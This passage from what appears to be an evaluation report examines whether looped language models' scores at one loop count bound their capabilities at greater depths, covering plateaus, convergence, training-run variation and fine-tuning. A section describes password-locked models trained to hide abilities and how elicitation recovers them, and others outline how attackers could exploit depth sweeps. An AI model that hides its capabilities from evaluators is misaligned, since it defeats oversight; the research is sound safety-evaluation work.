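ARLoop did not improve past its trained range either. Yao and colleagues trained two small versions (140 million and 370 million parameters) with one to four loops and tested them with one to eight. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell as the loop count increased to four and then stopped falling.

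This test required some new training, because ARLoop has no learned vectors for loops beyond those used in its training. Yao and colleagues trained new vectors on 500 million tokens and kept the rest of the model frozen. This gave the extra loops a better chance of helping than a configuration change alone would have, but perplexity still did not improve. Perplexity is only a rough guide to performance on tasks. In the same paper, ARLoop's design improved perplexity only modestly over a simpler looped design in small models, but it raised the GSM8K score by 5.2 points in a model with 600 million parameters. Performance on harder tasks could therefore change even when perplexity stays flat.

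In *dLoop*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which starts with a stretch of blank positions and fills them in over many steps, often several at a time. They trained LLaDA, an existing model of this kind with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, to repeat six middle layers up to three extra times at each step. They then ran it with up to five extra loops.

| Extra loops | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (untrained) | 5 (untrained) |
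|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (%) | 74.98 | 78.01 | 79.15 | 78.17 | 78.09 | 78.39 |
| MATH (%) | 25.37 | 27.17 | 27.37 | 26.17 | 26.47 | 26.77 |

dLoop's scores peak at two extra loops and hardly change after that. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so sampling error is around one point, and the small rise at five extra loops is not evidence of improvement by itself. dLoop's stability is less impressive than it looks next to Ouro, because dLoop's depth was increased much less. Going from three extra loops to five takes dLoop from 50 layer applications to 62, a 24% increase, while going from four loops to eight doubles Ouro's. dLoop might also decline if its depth were doubled.

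An extra loop helped more on some problems than on others. It raised dLoop's accuracy from 88% to 93% on 300 validation problems, and from 70% to 88% on the 43 problems where the model had needed the most steps without extra loops. Li and colleagues chose those 43 problems because the run without extra loops had gone badly on them, so accuracy would probably have risen somewhat on any second attempt. Still, the result suggests that an average over mostly easy questions can understate how much extra loops help on hard ones.

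How a model's scores vary with depth also depends on how it was trained. Training over a range of depths keeps more settings usable but can slightly weaken the model at the deepest one. When Li and colleagues trained a version with exactly two extra loops every time, its accuracy with no extra loops was 71.7%, compared with 75.0% for the version trained at mixed depths. At four loops, ARLoop's 370-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 12.01 if it had always trained at four, and a slightly worse perplexity of about 12.3 if its training depth had varied.

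Running a model at more loops than it was trained with can raise its scores slightly. In *UpLoop* (2026), the average score of a model trained with up to three loops rose from 58.07 to 58.55 when it was run at four. Some models trained without loops can also benefit from them. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) repeated a block of four middle layers in models that started with few layers and gained more during training. On a simple word-copying task, repeating the block as much as doubled their accuracy. Two repetitions were usually best, and more than two often lowered accuracy. A comparison model that had its full depth from the start rarely benefited. Loop count may therefore be worth testing in a few models that aren't sold as looped, though copying words is very different from a dangerous capability.

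### Stored knowledge and combining facts

Dangerous tasks differ in how much they depend on knowing facts and how much on combining them. Zhu and colleagues separated the two in controlled experiments on small new models trained for this purpose. The experiments compared looped and ordinary designs, and did not change the loop count of a finished model.

Zhu and colleagues measured stored knowledge by training models with 1 million to 40 million parameters on invented biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people. Each biography gave a person's gender, birth date, university, subject and employer. A program chose these details at random, so the researchers could calculate how much information a model had to store to reproduce them. Models with one loop and with four loops both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping did not increase how many facts a model could store.

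The results were different for tasks that combine facts. In one task, the model had to work out a nested arithmetic expression, using remainders after division by 23, without writing any steps. On expressions with 24 operations, a model with three layers scored 11% with one pass and 92% with four passes. An ordinary model with twelve separate layers, which does the same amount of computation as the four passes, scored 35%.

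This is an exception to the general finding that repeating a layer helps less than adding a new one. But even in this experiment, the advantage did not hold on expressions with 16 operations, where six layers run twice scored 88.5% and the twelve separate layers scored 94.4%.

In the other task, models learned invented relations between people and then answered questions that combined three of these relations, such as who taught the instructor of someone's mentor. Models with more loops learned to answer new questions from fewer examples. With the same examples, they also learned faster than an ordinary model that ran the same number of layers without reusing any.

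Zhu and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests why a few loops might go a long way. Suppose a model knows many single links, such as A to B and B to C, and has to say whether a chain connects two distant points. If every loop joins pairs of known paths end to end, the longest known path doubles each time. One loop extends it from one link to two, the next to four and the next to eight. The number of loops needed then grows as

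O(1 + log₂ D)

where D is the length of the longest of the shortest paths between connected points. A chain of 16 links would take only about one more loop than a chain of 8. The proof uses a simplified one-layer network whose attention can look both forwards and backwards, and Zhu and colleagues say that it does not by itself explain the measured advantage.

Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in the finished Ouro models when they broke down MMLU scores by subject. Extra loops raised scores much more in subjects that depend on reasoning than in those that depend mainly on knowledge.

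Even recall tests can underestimate a model if it runs too few loops. Geiping and colleagues describe SciQ as straightforward recall of scientific facts, yet Huginn's score on it doubled between one loop and 32. The weights and the information stored in them did not change, so the model must have needed several loops to use that information.

None of the experiments described here used hazardous tasks, so the following is inference. Scores on a multiple-choice test of facts about pathogens would probably rise sharply over the first loops and then level off, as they did on SciQ. Scores on a test that requires the model to work out why a laboratory procedure failed, or to chain several software flaws into one attack, would probably keep rising for longer, as they did on GSM8K. An evaluator who set the loop count at the point where recall scores level off could therefore run the multi-step test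 with too few loops. A flat curve on recall questions would also be weak evidence that extra loops add no danger.

A user can also supply missing facts. When Geiping and colleagues added a relevant fact to the prompt on OpenBookQA, Huginn's score at 32 loops rose from 38% to 49%. Some ordinary models gained as much or more (Pythia-12B gained 12.6 points), so the benefit is not specific to looped models. But a looped model that stores little knowledge and combines facts well could be more dangerous when given scientific papers than its closed-book score suggests. A hazard test could check this by varying the documents in the prompt together with the loop count.

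## Does a result at one depth bound what the model can do at greater depths?

A looped model's score usually rises over the first few loops and then levels off or falls. It is tempting to stop testing there and to assume that nobody could get more out of the model by looping further. Let r₀ be the tested loop count, S(r) the score at r loops with everything else unchanged, and r_max the available depth. The score at r₀ bounds the later ones only if

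S(r) ≤ S(r₀) for every r with r₀ < r ≤ r_max

A result at r₀ loops bounds what the model can do at greater depths only if there are no exceptions. The bound holds trivially if nobody can run more than r₀ loops, for example because the design has no parameters for another loop, or because the weights are secure on a server that fixes the loop count. Otherwise, the evaluator needs a reason to believe the bound holds at untested depths. The usual candidates are that the score has plateaued, that it has peaked and begun to fall, or that the model's internal state has stopped changing.

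### Plateaus

If scores are flat between two depths, the loops in between added little on the tested tasks. Some of the failed tasks may need a longer computation that is only partly done, so the model could still solve them at greater depth. Huginn's MMLU score, for instance, did not rise above guessing until 16 loops.

Small recurrent networks can improve at depths well beyond those used in training. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, trained networks on puzzles whose size they could vary. In one puzzle, the network has to work out, at every position in a string of zeros and ones, whether the number of ones so far is odd. The networks trained on 32-digit strings with at most 30 iterations. The best ones later solved over 97% of 512-digit strings, but needed about 200 iterations. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved an 801 ×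 801 maze with 20,000 iterations. An evaluator who tested only small puzzles could have seen accuracy level off early, and would not have learned that extra iterations help on large ones.

A poor score at the trained depth doesn't limit what a model can do at greater depths either. In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) trained some networks at a depth of only five layers. At that depth, the networks did badly even on problems like those they had trained on, but they reached perfect accuracy when run for many more iterations with the same weights.

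In these puzzles, the extra iterations finish a computation that has a definite end. *LSTM-UT* (Kavuncu and Hafez, 2026) instead uses Rule 30, a cellular automaton that can keep updating indefinitely. It consists of a row of cells, each on or off, that all update at once by a simple rule. Rule 30 is chaotic, so one wrong cell soon corrupts the rest of the row. The model had to carry out one update per loop and was trained with 1 to 12 loops.

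Whether the models worked beyond 12 loops depended on a small design choice. In six designs, part of the old state faded at every loop. All 30 training runs of these designs got nearly every row completely right at 60 loops, and 29 got more than half the rows right at 1,000. In three designs without fading, none of the 15 runs kept accuracy above 95% past 31 loops. One of the successful designs differed from one of the failures only in multiplying the old state by 0.9 at each loop. Tests within the trained range would not have revealed this difference, because the plain model without fading also fitted that range well. All of these models have fewer than 100,000 parameters, so the results are little evidence of how far a language model would get, but they show that trained depth is not a general limit.

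### Decline after a peak

A score that falls with depth seems to be better evidence of a limit at greater depths than one that stays flat. Bansal and colleagues saw such a decline in earlier recurrent networks, which solved small mazes but lost the solution if they kept iterating, and called it "overthinking". Those networks received the maze only at the start, and small errors built up in their internal state until the information about the maze was gone.

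Bansal and colleagues fed a copy of the puzzle into every iteration. They also trained the network to continue from half-finished solutions after a random number of iterations, so that it could not learn steps that work only at a particular count. On mazes and digit strings, the first change was enough to stop the collapse. On chess puzzles, the network needed both changes, and without them accuracy fell badly after about 70 iterations. Overthinking therefore depends on the design and training, so an evaluator can't assume that a new model will decline because an older one did.

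A decline would support a bound if its cause could only get worse with more loops. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, worked out one such cause mathematically. Their model receives a graph, a set of N points with lines between some of them, and has to decide for every pair of points whether a path connects them. It is a single attention block, and its state is a table with one entry for each pair. After t loops the table is

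H_t = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) × (P^(3^t) − E)

P describes one step of spreading information from each point to its neighbors, and E is a table whose entries are all 1/N. After t loops, P is raised to the power 3^t, which spreads the information 3^t steps, so three loops cover 27 steps and six cover 729. The trained weights affect the result only through the number γ.

If γ were exactly 1, extra loops would spread information further and do no harm. Yang and colleagues prove that training with K loops instead leads to

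γ = (1 + δ/κ)^(−2/(3^K − 1))

Here δ is the error that remains because K loops don't quite finish the spreading, and κ is the average number of separate pieces in a training graph, minus one. Whenever δ is above zero, γ is below 1. Training shifts the table slightly towards E because this reduces the leftover error. The shift is the best compromise at the trained depth, but every further loop compounds it. Eventually the table is almost uniform, and the model labels every pair as connected.

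The result is a range of useful loop counts. The lower end depends on the test graph, with long, thin graphs needing more loops because information has further to travel. The upper end depends on both the test graph and the training, and it rises as K grows. For example, Yang and colleagues trained a block with three loops on graphs made of eight four-point paths and tested it on two 16-point paths. It got every pair right with six loops, but missed connections with too few and found false ones with too many.

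The paper's formulas guarantee success in this example from 6 to 10 loops and failure at 12 or more. The factor that multiplies the useful part of the table is 0.99 at 6 loops, 0.61 at 10 and 0.01 at 12. An evaluator who tested at the trained depth of 3 loops would have seen the model fail and had no evidence that it would give a perfect answer at 6.

Yang and colleagues also prove how far a model can go beyond its trained depth. Let H be the number of loops that the hardest training graphs need. Under some conditions on the training graphs, the number of extra loops guaranteed to be useful grows in proportion to H × 3^(K − H), so it rises exponentially with K − H. They trained models on paths of 13 points, for which H is about 5, then looked for the longest paths that each model could solve at its best loop count.

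| Loops in training | Longest path solved (points) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 56 |
| 5 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 4,096 (the longest tested) |

Nobody has shown that language models behave similarly. If they do, those trained with more loops than their training tasks needed would have the most unused potential at greater depths.

The proofs cover only this graph task and a very simplified model with no feed-forward layers and no softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights. They also assume unlimited training data and starting weights with a special symmetry. A safety bound would need a guarantee that the model fails at certain depths, but the window only guarantees success. In the example above, neither guarantee covers 11 loops. In tests on random graphs, models often succeeded at depths outside the guaranteed window. The theory explains why a score can rise and then fall permanently,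 but an evaluator can't use it to predict where that will happen in a language model.

### A state that has stopped changing

A fixed point is a state s* that the core R, given the embedded input e, returns unchanged:

s* = R(e, s*)

Once the model reaches a fixed point on an input, every further loop gives the same state and so the same prediction. The result for that input therefore holds exactly at all greater depths, whereas plateaus and declines are trends that might not continue.

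Anil and colleagues use two rules to show when repeated steps settle on a value. Under x → x + 1, the value grows forever, and its size depends on the starting value and the number of steps. Under x → (x + 1)/2, it approaches 1 from any starting value. For example, 9 becomes 5, then 3, then 2, then 1.5. They call a network path independent if its long-run behavior for a given input doesn't depend on where it started.

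To test this, Anil and colleagues ran the network on one input until it settled, then ran it again on the same input, starting from the state it reached on a different input. The score is the cosine similarity of the two results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. On 13 × 13 mazes, a network that scored 1.00 solved every maze, and one that scored 0.32 solved 87%. They then searched for starting states that would make the networks give wrong answers. The lower-scoring network's accuracy dropped to zero, while the other network still solved every maze.

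Path independence helps a state to settle, after which extra loops are harmless. But Anil and colleagues also found that path-independent networks gained the most from running past their trained depth, while the others got worse. Networks became more path independent when they were trained with random starting states or a varying number of loops, and Huginn's developers used both methods. The capabilities of a model like Huginn may therefore be easier to bound once its state has settled, but more likely to improve with extra loops until then.

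The bound covers only the input on which the state settled, and harder inputs can take more loops to settle. In a language model, each token of the answer also has its own state. If a token's state is still changing, an extra loop could change that token, and every later token would then be generated from different text. An evaluator would have to check that the state settled for the prompt and for every token of the answer.

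A fixed point also doesn't show what the model can do at smaller depths. In the graph model of Yang and colleagues, the state settles at the uniform table E, which contains no information about the graph. A test at 20 loops would correctly show that more loops would not help, but it would miss the correct answer at six loops.

Some networks repeat a cycle of states instead of settling on one. Anil and colleagues found one that did this and still had 99.98% accuracy on mazes. For such a network, the evaluator would need to check the output at every point of the cycle. In the Rule 30 task, the correct row keeps changing, so a model whose state settles has failed. The evaluator can't argue from convergence for a model that does useful work of this kind at every loop.

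### Why a small step is not proof of convergence

Evaluators can see only that the state moved very little between two loops, not that it has reached a fixed point, and small movements can add up. If the steps have lengths 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they shrink towards zero but their sum grows without limit.

A bound on the remaining movement requires a bound on how fast the steps shrink. If every step is at most q times as long as the one before, with q below 1, the total distance still to travel is at most

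(length of the last step) × q / (1 − q)

If each step is at most q times as long as the one before, then with q = 0.5 the state can move no further in total than the length of its last step, while with q = 0.99 it could move up to 99 times that length. The evaluator also has to know that this limit will hold at depths nobody has run, and measurements at smaller depths only suggest that it will.

In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) measured these steps in a small 12-layer language model that looped some of its layers. The steps became short within 5 to 10 loops, but each still pointed about 50 to 60 degrees away from the one before. A rule that stopped looping once a step was shorter than a threshold made the model's predictions worse at higher thresholds, because it stopped some computations too early.

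Pappone and colleagues got better results by stopping when two successive steps were nearly identical, twice in a row. This rule saves time without much loss of quality, but meeting it doesn't prove convergence. If each step adds 1 to a value, all steps are identical, so the rule would stop almost at once even though the value never settles. Their measurements are also averages over many tokens in one small model, so a few tokens that converge slowly could have gone unnoticed.

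### Differences between training runs

Even a carefully measured curve applies only to the set of weights it was measured on. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained the same small models 32 times each to add binary numbers. Each model's runs differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. The models trained on numbers with fewer than 20 digits and were tested on numbers with 20 to 60. An answer counted only if every digit was right, and a looped model got credit if it was right at any loop count in the tested range.

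| Model | Standard deviation of accuracy between runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, 3 layers | 0.009 |
| Ordinary, 60 layers | 0.005 |
| Looped, always 20 loops in training | 0.087 |
| Looped, as many loops as digits | 0.122 |

Accuracy on longer numbers varied roughly ten times as much or more between runs of the looped models as between runs of ordinary models. Some looped models could add numbers much longer than those they had trained on, while others failed soon after 20 digits, despite similar accuracy on short numbers. Fixing either the starting weights or the data order didn't reduce the variation. Part of this contrast arises because the ordinary models did badly on long numbers in nearly every run, which left little room for their results to differ.

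The test varied the length of the numbers and let the model use its best loop count, so it doesn't directly measure how depth curves differ, but the Rule 30 experiments do. Kavuncu and Hafez trained one design five times from different starting weights. The worst run stayed above 95% accuracy only up to 19 loops, while the best was still above 95% at 60, where the test ended. A developer who had measured only the worst run would have set the limit far too low for the best one.

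Training at varied depths reduces the variation between runs. When Kuo and colleagues chose the loop count at random from a range around the number of digits, the standard deviation of the runs' average accuracy fell from 9.9 to 5.9 percentage points. Successive versions of a commercial model may also differ less than these runs, since developers often continue training from existing weights. Nobody appears to have measured this for large looped models, so a curve from one checkpoint supports only a guess about the next checkpoint's curve.

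### Tasks solved at some depth

All of this concerns average scores, and a model's average can fall even as it becomes able to do new things. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks at four loops and 50 at eight. Its average drops by ten points, so the bound on S holds. But if 8 of those 50 are tasks it failed at four loops, someone who tries both settings can solve 68.

The two averages alone don't reveal this. If all 50 tasks were among the original 60, the total would be 60. If the two sets overlapped as little as possible, they would share only 10 tasks and the total would be 100. To rule out new abilities, an evaluator needs a stronger condition than the one on S:

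Solved(r) ⊆ Solved(r₀) for every r with r₀ < r ≤ r_max

In words, every task that the model solves at a greater depth must be one that it already solved at r₀.

Kuo and colleagues measured something close to this total. They compared accuracy at one prescribed loop count with the share of problems the model got right at one or more counts from 1 to slightly more than the problem's length. Besides addition, they tested the model on a simple problem with nested brackets, listing the distinct symbols in a sequence, and copying a sequence. The table gives percentages for problems longer than those in training.

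| Task | Trained at 20 loops: prescribed count | Trained at 20 loops: any count | Trained at random counts: prescribed count | Trained at random counts: any count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 17.8 | 34.2 | 29.6 | 30.9 |
| Brackets | 51.8 | 84.6 | 85.4 | 88.2 |
| Distinct symbols | 24.4 | 66.1 | 68.8 | 73.2 |
| Copying | 33.0 | 62.3 | 54.4 | 55.9 |

Testing at 20 loops missed between a third and two thirds of the problems that models trained at exactly 20 loops could solve at some depth, but less than a tenth for models trained at random loop counts. These gaps are approximate because the averages come from partly different sets of runs. Lucky guesses probably don't explain the gaps on addition, because the whole answer had to be right, but they would matter a lot on a multiple-choice test. On any test with random sampling, repeated attempts at a single depth would also solve some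 additional tasks, so a sweep across depths needs to control for both effects.

How much the total matters depends on whether the user can recognize a correct answer. An attacker who wants to break into a computer can run the model at several depths, try each result on a copy of the target, and keep the one that works. The failures waste only time and computing power. Someone who asks for a way to make a toxin may have no safe or cheap way to check the answer. They would have to choose a depth in advance, so the score at that depth would be a better guide to the danger than the total.

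### When a bound is defensible

The simplest defense is to run the test at r_max and at enough lower depths that only small gaps remain. The evaluator then measures any decline instead of predicting it. The decline is more convincing if the model visibly breaks down on all kinds of tasks, as Ouro does when its output turns into endless repetition, and if no task becomes solvable at the depths in between.

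If the full test is too expensive to run at r_max, evidence that the model's internal state has settled can replace testing over part of the depth range. The evaluator would need to show that the state converges to the same point from different starting states, that the change per loop shrinks at a steady rate, and that the answers stay the same over many more loops. This has to hold for complete answers to the hardest tasks in the test, with the same prompts and cache settings, and a few runs at r_max should confirm it. Without such evidence, a plateau in scores is a weak argument that more loops won't help, especially if the model fails nearly all of the hard tasks, because an unfinished computation can also produce a score near zero.

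The number of tasks tested also limits the claim. Suppose a model fails 40 tasks at r₀ and solves none of them at any greater depth. If the 40 are a fair sample of such tasks, then at 95% confidence the model could still solve up to about 7% of all such tasks at some greater depth. That rate might be enough for an attacker who can choose among many targets. An evaluator should therefore state the bound as a maximum rate for a specific kind of task, up to a specific loop count.

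It should also name the exact weights. A new checkpoint needs its own measurements, and a bound that holds for the released weights may fail after someone trains them further.

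## Can further training make greater depths useful?

Even if a model's score falls past its trained depth, further training may make those depths useful. In Yang and colleagues' graph model, for instance, training with more loops moves the failure to greater depths.

Let S_B(r) be the best score anyone could reach at r loops with a training budget of B. A sweep with frozen weights measures S₀(r), the case with no training. S_B(r) is at least as high as S₀(r), because training is optional. But a decline in S₀ between three and four loops doesn't settle whether S_B declines too. To find out, an evaluator has to train the model and test it again. One training run gives only a lower bound on S_B(r), since a better method might exist.

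### Three and four loops in UpLoop

*UpLoop* makes this comparison directly. It starts from Qwen3-4B Base, an ordinary model with 36 layers. The first and last three layers run once, and each of the 30 layers between them runs r times before the next one starts, so the effective depth is 96 layers when r is 3 and 126 when r is 4.

The first pass through each layer works as it did in the original model. In later passes, learned gates scale down what the layer adds to the internal state. Every layer has separate gates for every loop, so a model trained at three loops has none for a fourth. To run this model at four loops, the developers copied the gates of the third loop. They also trained a second model at four loops from the same base model, again using supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) with about 13 billion tokens.

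| Benchmark | Trained at 3, run at 3 | Trained at 3, run at 4 | Trained at 4, run at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 36.61 | 34.66 | 39.53 |
| AIME 2026 | 36.09 | 33.99 | 39.27 |
| MATH-500 | 85.60 | 84.60 | 84.00 |
| OlympiadBench | 60.81 | 59.52 | 59.00 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 68.29 | 71.95 | 73.78 |
| Aider (editing code) | 43.61 | 43.86 | 37.59 |
| BFCL-v3 (using tools) | 66.14 | 65.91 | 63.21 |
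| Average of 20 benchmarks | 58.07 | 58.55 | 58.70 |

On AIME 2025, the model trained at four loops scores 3 points higher than the three-loop model. An evaluator who raised the loop count from three to four without further training would see the score fall by 2 points, and might conclude that a fourth loop hurts performance. AIME 2026 shows the same pattern.

The averages differ much less, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. A fourth loop raises the average by 0.48 points without further training and by 0.63 with it. The model trained at four loops scores higher than the three-loop model on 14 of the 20 benchmarks and lower on Aider, BFCL-v3, OlympiadBench, MATH-500, BigCodeBench (programming) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). It scores higher than the three-loop model run at four loops on 10 of the 20.

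Training a model at a greater depth therefore does not replace testing the frozen weights at that depth. On Aider, someone who added a loop without further training would get a score 6 points higher than someone who trained the model for the extra loop.

The AIME results also need some caution because each contest has only 30 questions. The developers sampled 64 answers to each question, which removes most of the luck in sampling, but each column appears to come from a single training run, and another run might differ by a few points. The four-loop model came from its own training run, which used three loops from step 700 to step 1,000 and then four loops for about 2,000 steps. Training the finished three-loop model further at four loops would follow a similar path, but UpLoop's developers did not try this.

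### Converting ordinary models

An attacker doesn't need to start with a looped model. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (McLeish, Li and colleagues, 2025) converted TinyLlama, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2, three ordinary models of about 1 billion parameters each, into looped models. This works because each layer of a transformer adds to a shared internal state instead of replacing it, so a later layer's output is similar enough in form to serve as input to an earlier one.

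TinyLlama has 22 layers. McLeish and colleagues used the first four as the prelude, layers 11 to 18 as the looped block and the last four as the coda. They deleted the other six layers, which left about 700 million parameters. As in Huginn, a small added layer feeds the prelude's output into every loop.

Running many loops from the first step would waste computation, so they raised the loop count gradually. They drew loop counts at random, as Huginn's developers did, but over the first three quarters of training the mean rose as

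mean at step t = ⌈m × (1 − √(1 − t/T))⌉

Here m is the final mean, T is the step at which the increase ends, and the brackets indicate rounding up. With m = 16, the mean is only 5 halfway through the increase, and most of the deep training comes late.

McLeish and colleagues trained each model on about 50 billion tokens of mathematical web text. The table shows the converted TinyLlama models' GSM8K scores (%) by mean depth in training and loop count in the test.

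| Mean loops in training | 1 loop | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.6 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.7 |
| 8 | 15.2 | 34.3 | 40.5 | 40.9 |
| 16 | 11.4 | 32.4 | 42.2 | 43.9 |

From 8 to 32 loops, each model's score stays within about half a point of its 8-loop score. An evaluator who tested only the first model at a range of depths would correctly find that those weights plateau at 38%, but training with more loops raised the plateau to about 44%. It also lowered the score at one loop from 18% to 11%, so a test at one loop would have ranked the three models in the wrong order.

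The deeper models also used more computation on the same text. McLeish and colleagues estimate training cost as

operations = (6N₁ + 2N₂) × D

D is the number of training tokens. N₁ counts the parameters in layer applications that training backpropagates through, which include at most the last eight loops. N₂ counts those in earlier loops, which training only runs forward. Both count a repeated layer each time it runs. For the converted TinyLlama, this gives about 5 × 10²⁰ operations at a mean of 4 loops and 1.2 × 10²¹ at 16, before the reduction from gradually increasing the number of loops. Training the original model on the same tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁰. Training with more loops gave larger GSM8K gains for the same computation in OLMo and Llama, but not in TinyLlama.

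Deleting layers damages a model, so testing it without enough recovery training can understate its capabilities. When McLeish and colleagues trained the converted TinyLlama directly on 26 billion tokens of mixed web text and instruction data, it scored 32.7% on ARC-Challenge at 32 loops. When they first trained it on another 26 billion tokens of ordinary web text to repair the damage, it scored 37.7%. The extra stage made little difference on GSM8K, where the two versions scored 52.0% and 51.2%. The original TinyLlama scored 46.2% and 45.2% after the same training.

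Much smaller changes can also add useful loops, at least on a narrow task. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, converted a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and trained it to carry out one step of a task in each loop. Training 6 million added parameters, with the original weights frozen, gave 83.8% accuracy, compared with 84.0% when 180 million parameters were trained. The converted model kept at least 70% accuracy through 18 loops, about 1.5 times the depth covered by its step-by-step training. At one loop, it did about as well as the original model on ARC questions, so a test at that setting would not reveal what the extra loops had added.

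### Moving gains from deep runs into shallow ones

Deep runs can also teach a model to do better at shallow depths. Chen, Elsdon and Goksen (2026), in *Learning from Recurrence*, converted the 16-layer OLMo 2 model without deleting any layers and looped four from the middle. They trained versions with mean depths of 4, 8 and 32 loops on up to 50 billion tokens each. Each version then learned from its own deeper runs in two steps:

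1. The frozen model answered thousands of mathematics questions at its mean depth, always choosing the token it ranked highest. The researchers kept every answer, right or wrong.
2. They trained the looped block to reproduce these answers in a single pass, and left all other weights unchanged.

Chen and colleagues call this "preference write-back", where "preference" means which token the model ranks first. It differs from ordinary preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

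| Mean depth | One loop, before | One loop, after | Mean depth, before | Mean depth, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.86 | 48.52 | 56.18 | 62.70 |
| 8 | 22.59 | 37.38 | 56.33 | 62.85 |
| 32 | 4.09 | 31.84 | 57.01 | 62.09 |

These GSM8K scores show that the gains moved only partly to the shallow runs. In each model, the score at one loop rose by about half of the original gap between shallow and deep runs. The deep runs also improved, so they stayed 14 to 30 points ahead.

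This is enough to make a shallow-only test out of date. A company that served the third model at one loop, and tested it only at that depth, would have recorded a score of 4%. After 18 GPU-hours spent generating 10,000 answers at 32 loops and 2 GPU-hours spent training on them, the model would have scored 32% at one loop.

The one-loop improvement depended on the deep answers. Training the mean-depth-4 model on its own one-loop answers instead lowered its one-loop score to 38.06%. The transfer also varied between benchmarks. On AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, one-loop scores fell in two of the three models.

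The transfer may take so little training because deeper loops change few of the model's choices. Chen and colleagues decoded the mean-depth-4 model's state after every loop while it wrote solutions at four loops. The top-ranked token stayed the same across loops at 95.6% of positions, so it changed at only about four of the roughly 96 positions in an average solution. When the final choice differed from the first loop's, it was almost always among the first loop's top five.

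Chen and colleagues then applied the same method to public looped models, using only 1,024 training questions. Retro-OLMo is one of the models McLeish and colleagues converted, and LoopUS is another converted model.

| Model | One loop, before | One loop, after | Deep run, before | Deep run, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (32 loops) | 0.00 | 1.59 | 32.37 | 32.68 |
| Retro-OLMo (16 loops) | 29.49 | 33.97 | 45.87 | 48.60 |
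| Ouro (4 loops) | 26.16 | 38.67 | 79.68 | 77.18 |
| LoopUS (8 loops) | 0.08 | 55.65 | 48.82 | 48.67 |

Huginn barely changed, so the method doesn't work on every model. LoopUS went from one correct answer in 1,319 to more than half, and its new score at one loop is higher than its old score at eight. An evaluator therefore can't assume that shallow runs will score no higher after training than the best run in a sweep with frozen weights.

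### Fine-tuning as elicitation

Evaluators were already using fine-tuning to look for hidden abilities before looped models became common. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested how well this works by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

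On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. But when the examples came from a weaker model, performance often stayed well below the true level, however many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an evaluation of Claude 3, for which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude.

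Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers, was less reliable. It often worked when the locked model already got some answers right, but it failed on mathematics, where the model almost never produced a correct solution. A looped model whose output breaks down at high loop counts would probably have the same problem. An evaluator could first train the model on examples it wrote at a depth where it works well. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they trained their mean-depth-32 model on its own eight-loop answers, which raised its score at 32 loops from 57.01% to 62.85%.

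UpLoop's AIME results support fine-tuning a looped model at the depth to be tested when that depth is new to the model, but training at a shallower depth sometimes works better. Chen and colleagues trained their mean-depth-4 model on the same four-loop answers through either one loop or four. Tested at four loops, it scored 62.70% after one-loop training and 56.86% after four-loop training. In a version that received the input only at the start, the two methods gave nearly equal GSM8K scores, and four-loop training did better on another benchmark. Evaluators should therefore try training at both the target depth and a shallow one, and retest all depths after each training run.

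The evaluator also has to say how much training the test allowed, because the budgets in these experiments differ enormously.

| Work | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues | One to a few hundred good examples | Recovered most of the hidden ability on three of four tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | 10,000 questions, 20 GPU-hours | Raised a one-loop GSM8K score from 4% to 32% |
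| UpLoop | About 13 billion tokens | Turned an ordinary 4B model into a looped one |
| McLeish and colleagues | About 50 billion tokens | Turned ordinary 1B models into looped ones |

The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token puts the four-loop UpLoop run at about 10²¹ operations, not counting attention. A chip sustaining 400 trillion operations per second would need about 700 hours. A small company or a well-funded criminal group could afford that, though larger models would cost much more.

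A useful budget gives the total computation, the amount and source of the training data, the loop counts used in training and the number of attempts. The number of trained parameters is of little use by itself, since Shapiro's two versions scored almost the same even though one had 30 times as many trained parameters as the other.

### Revealing or creating a capability

One objection is that enough training creates a capability instead of revealing one. Many models could learn to write cyberattacks from enough working examples, so a test that allowed such training would provide little information about the model under review. Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar distinction for prompts. They consider it fair to ask a model to act as a professional translator, but not to include a French–English dictionary in the prompt, because that supplies the ability being tested. They also treat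 very large fine-tuning runs as teaching new capabilities.

The experiments on looped models differ in how clearly they separate existing ability from new skill. In write-back, the model generated its own training answers and nobody corrected them, so the shallow runs mostly gained abilities the deep runs already had. UpLoop trained on 13 billion tokens of example answers, and its results don't show how much of the gain came from better use of the fourth loop and how much from new mathematical skill.

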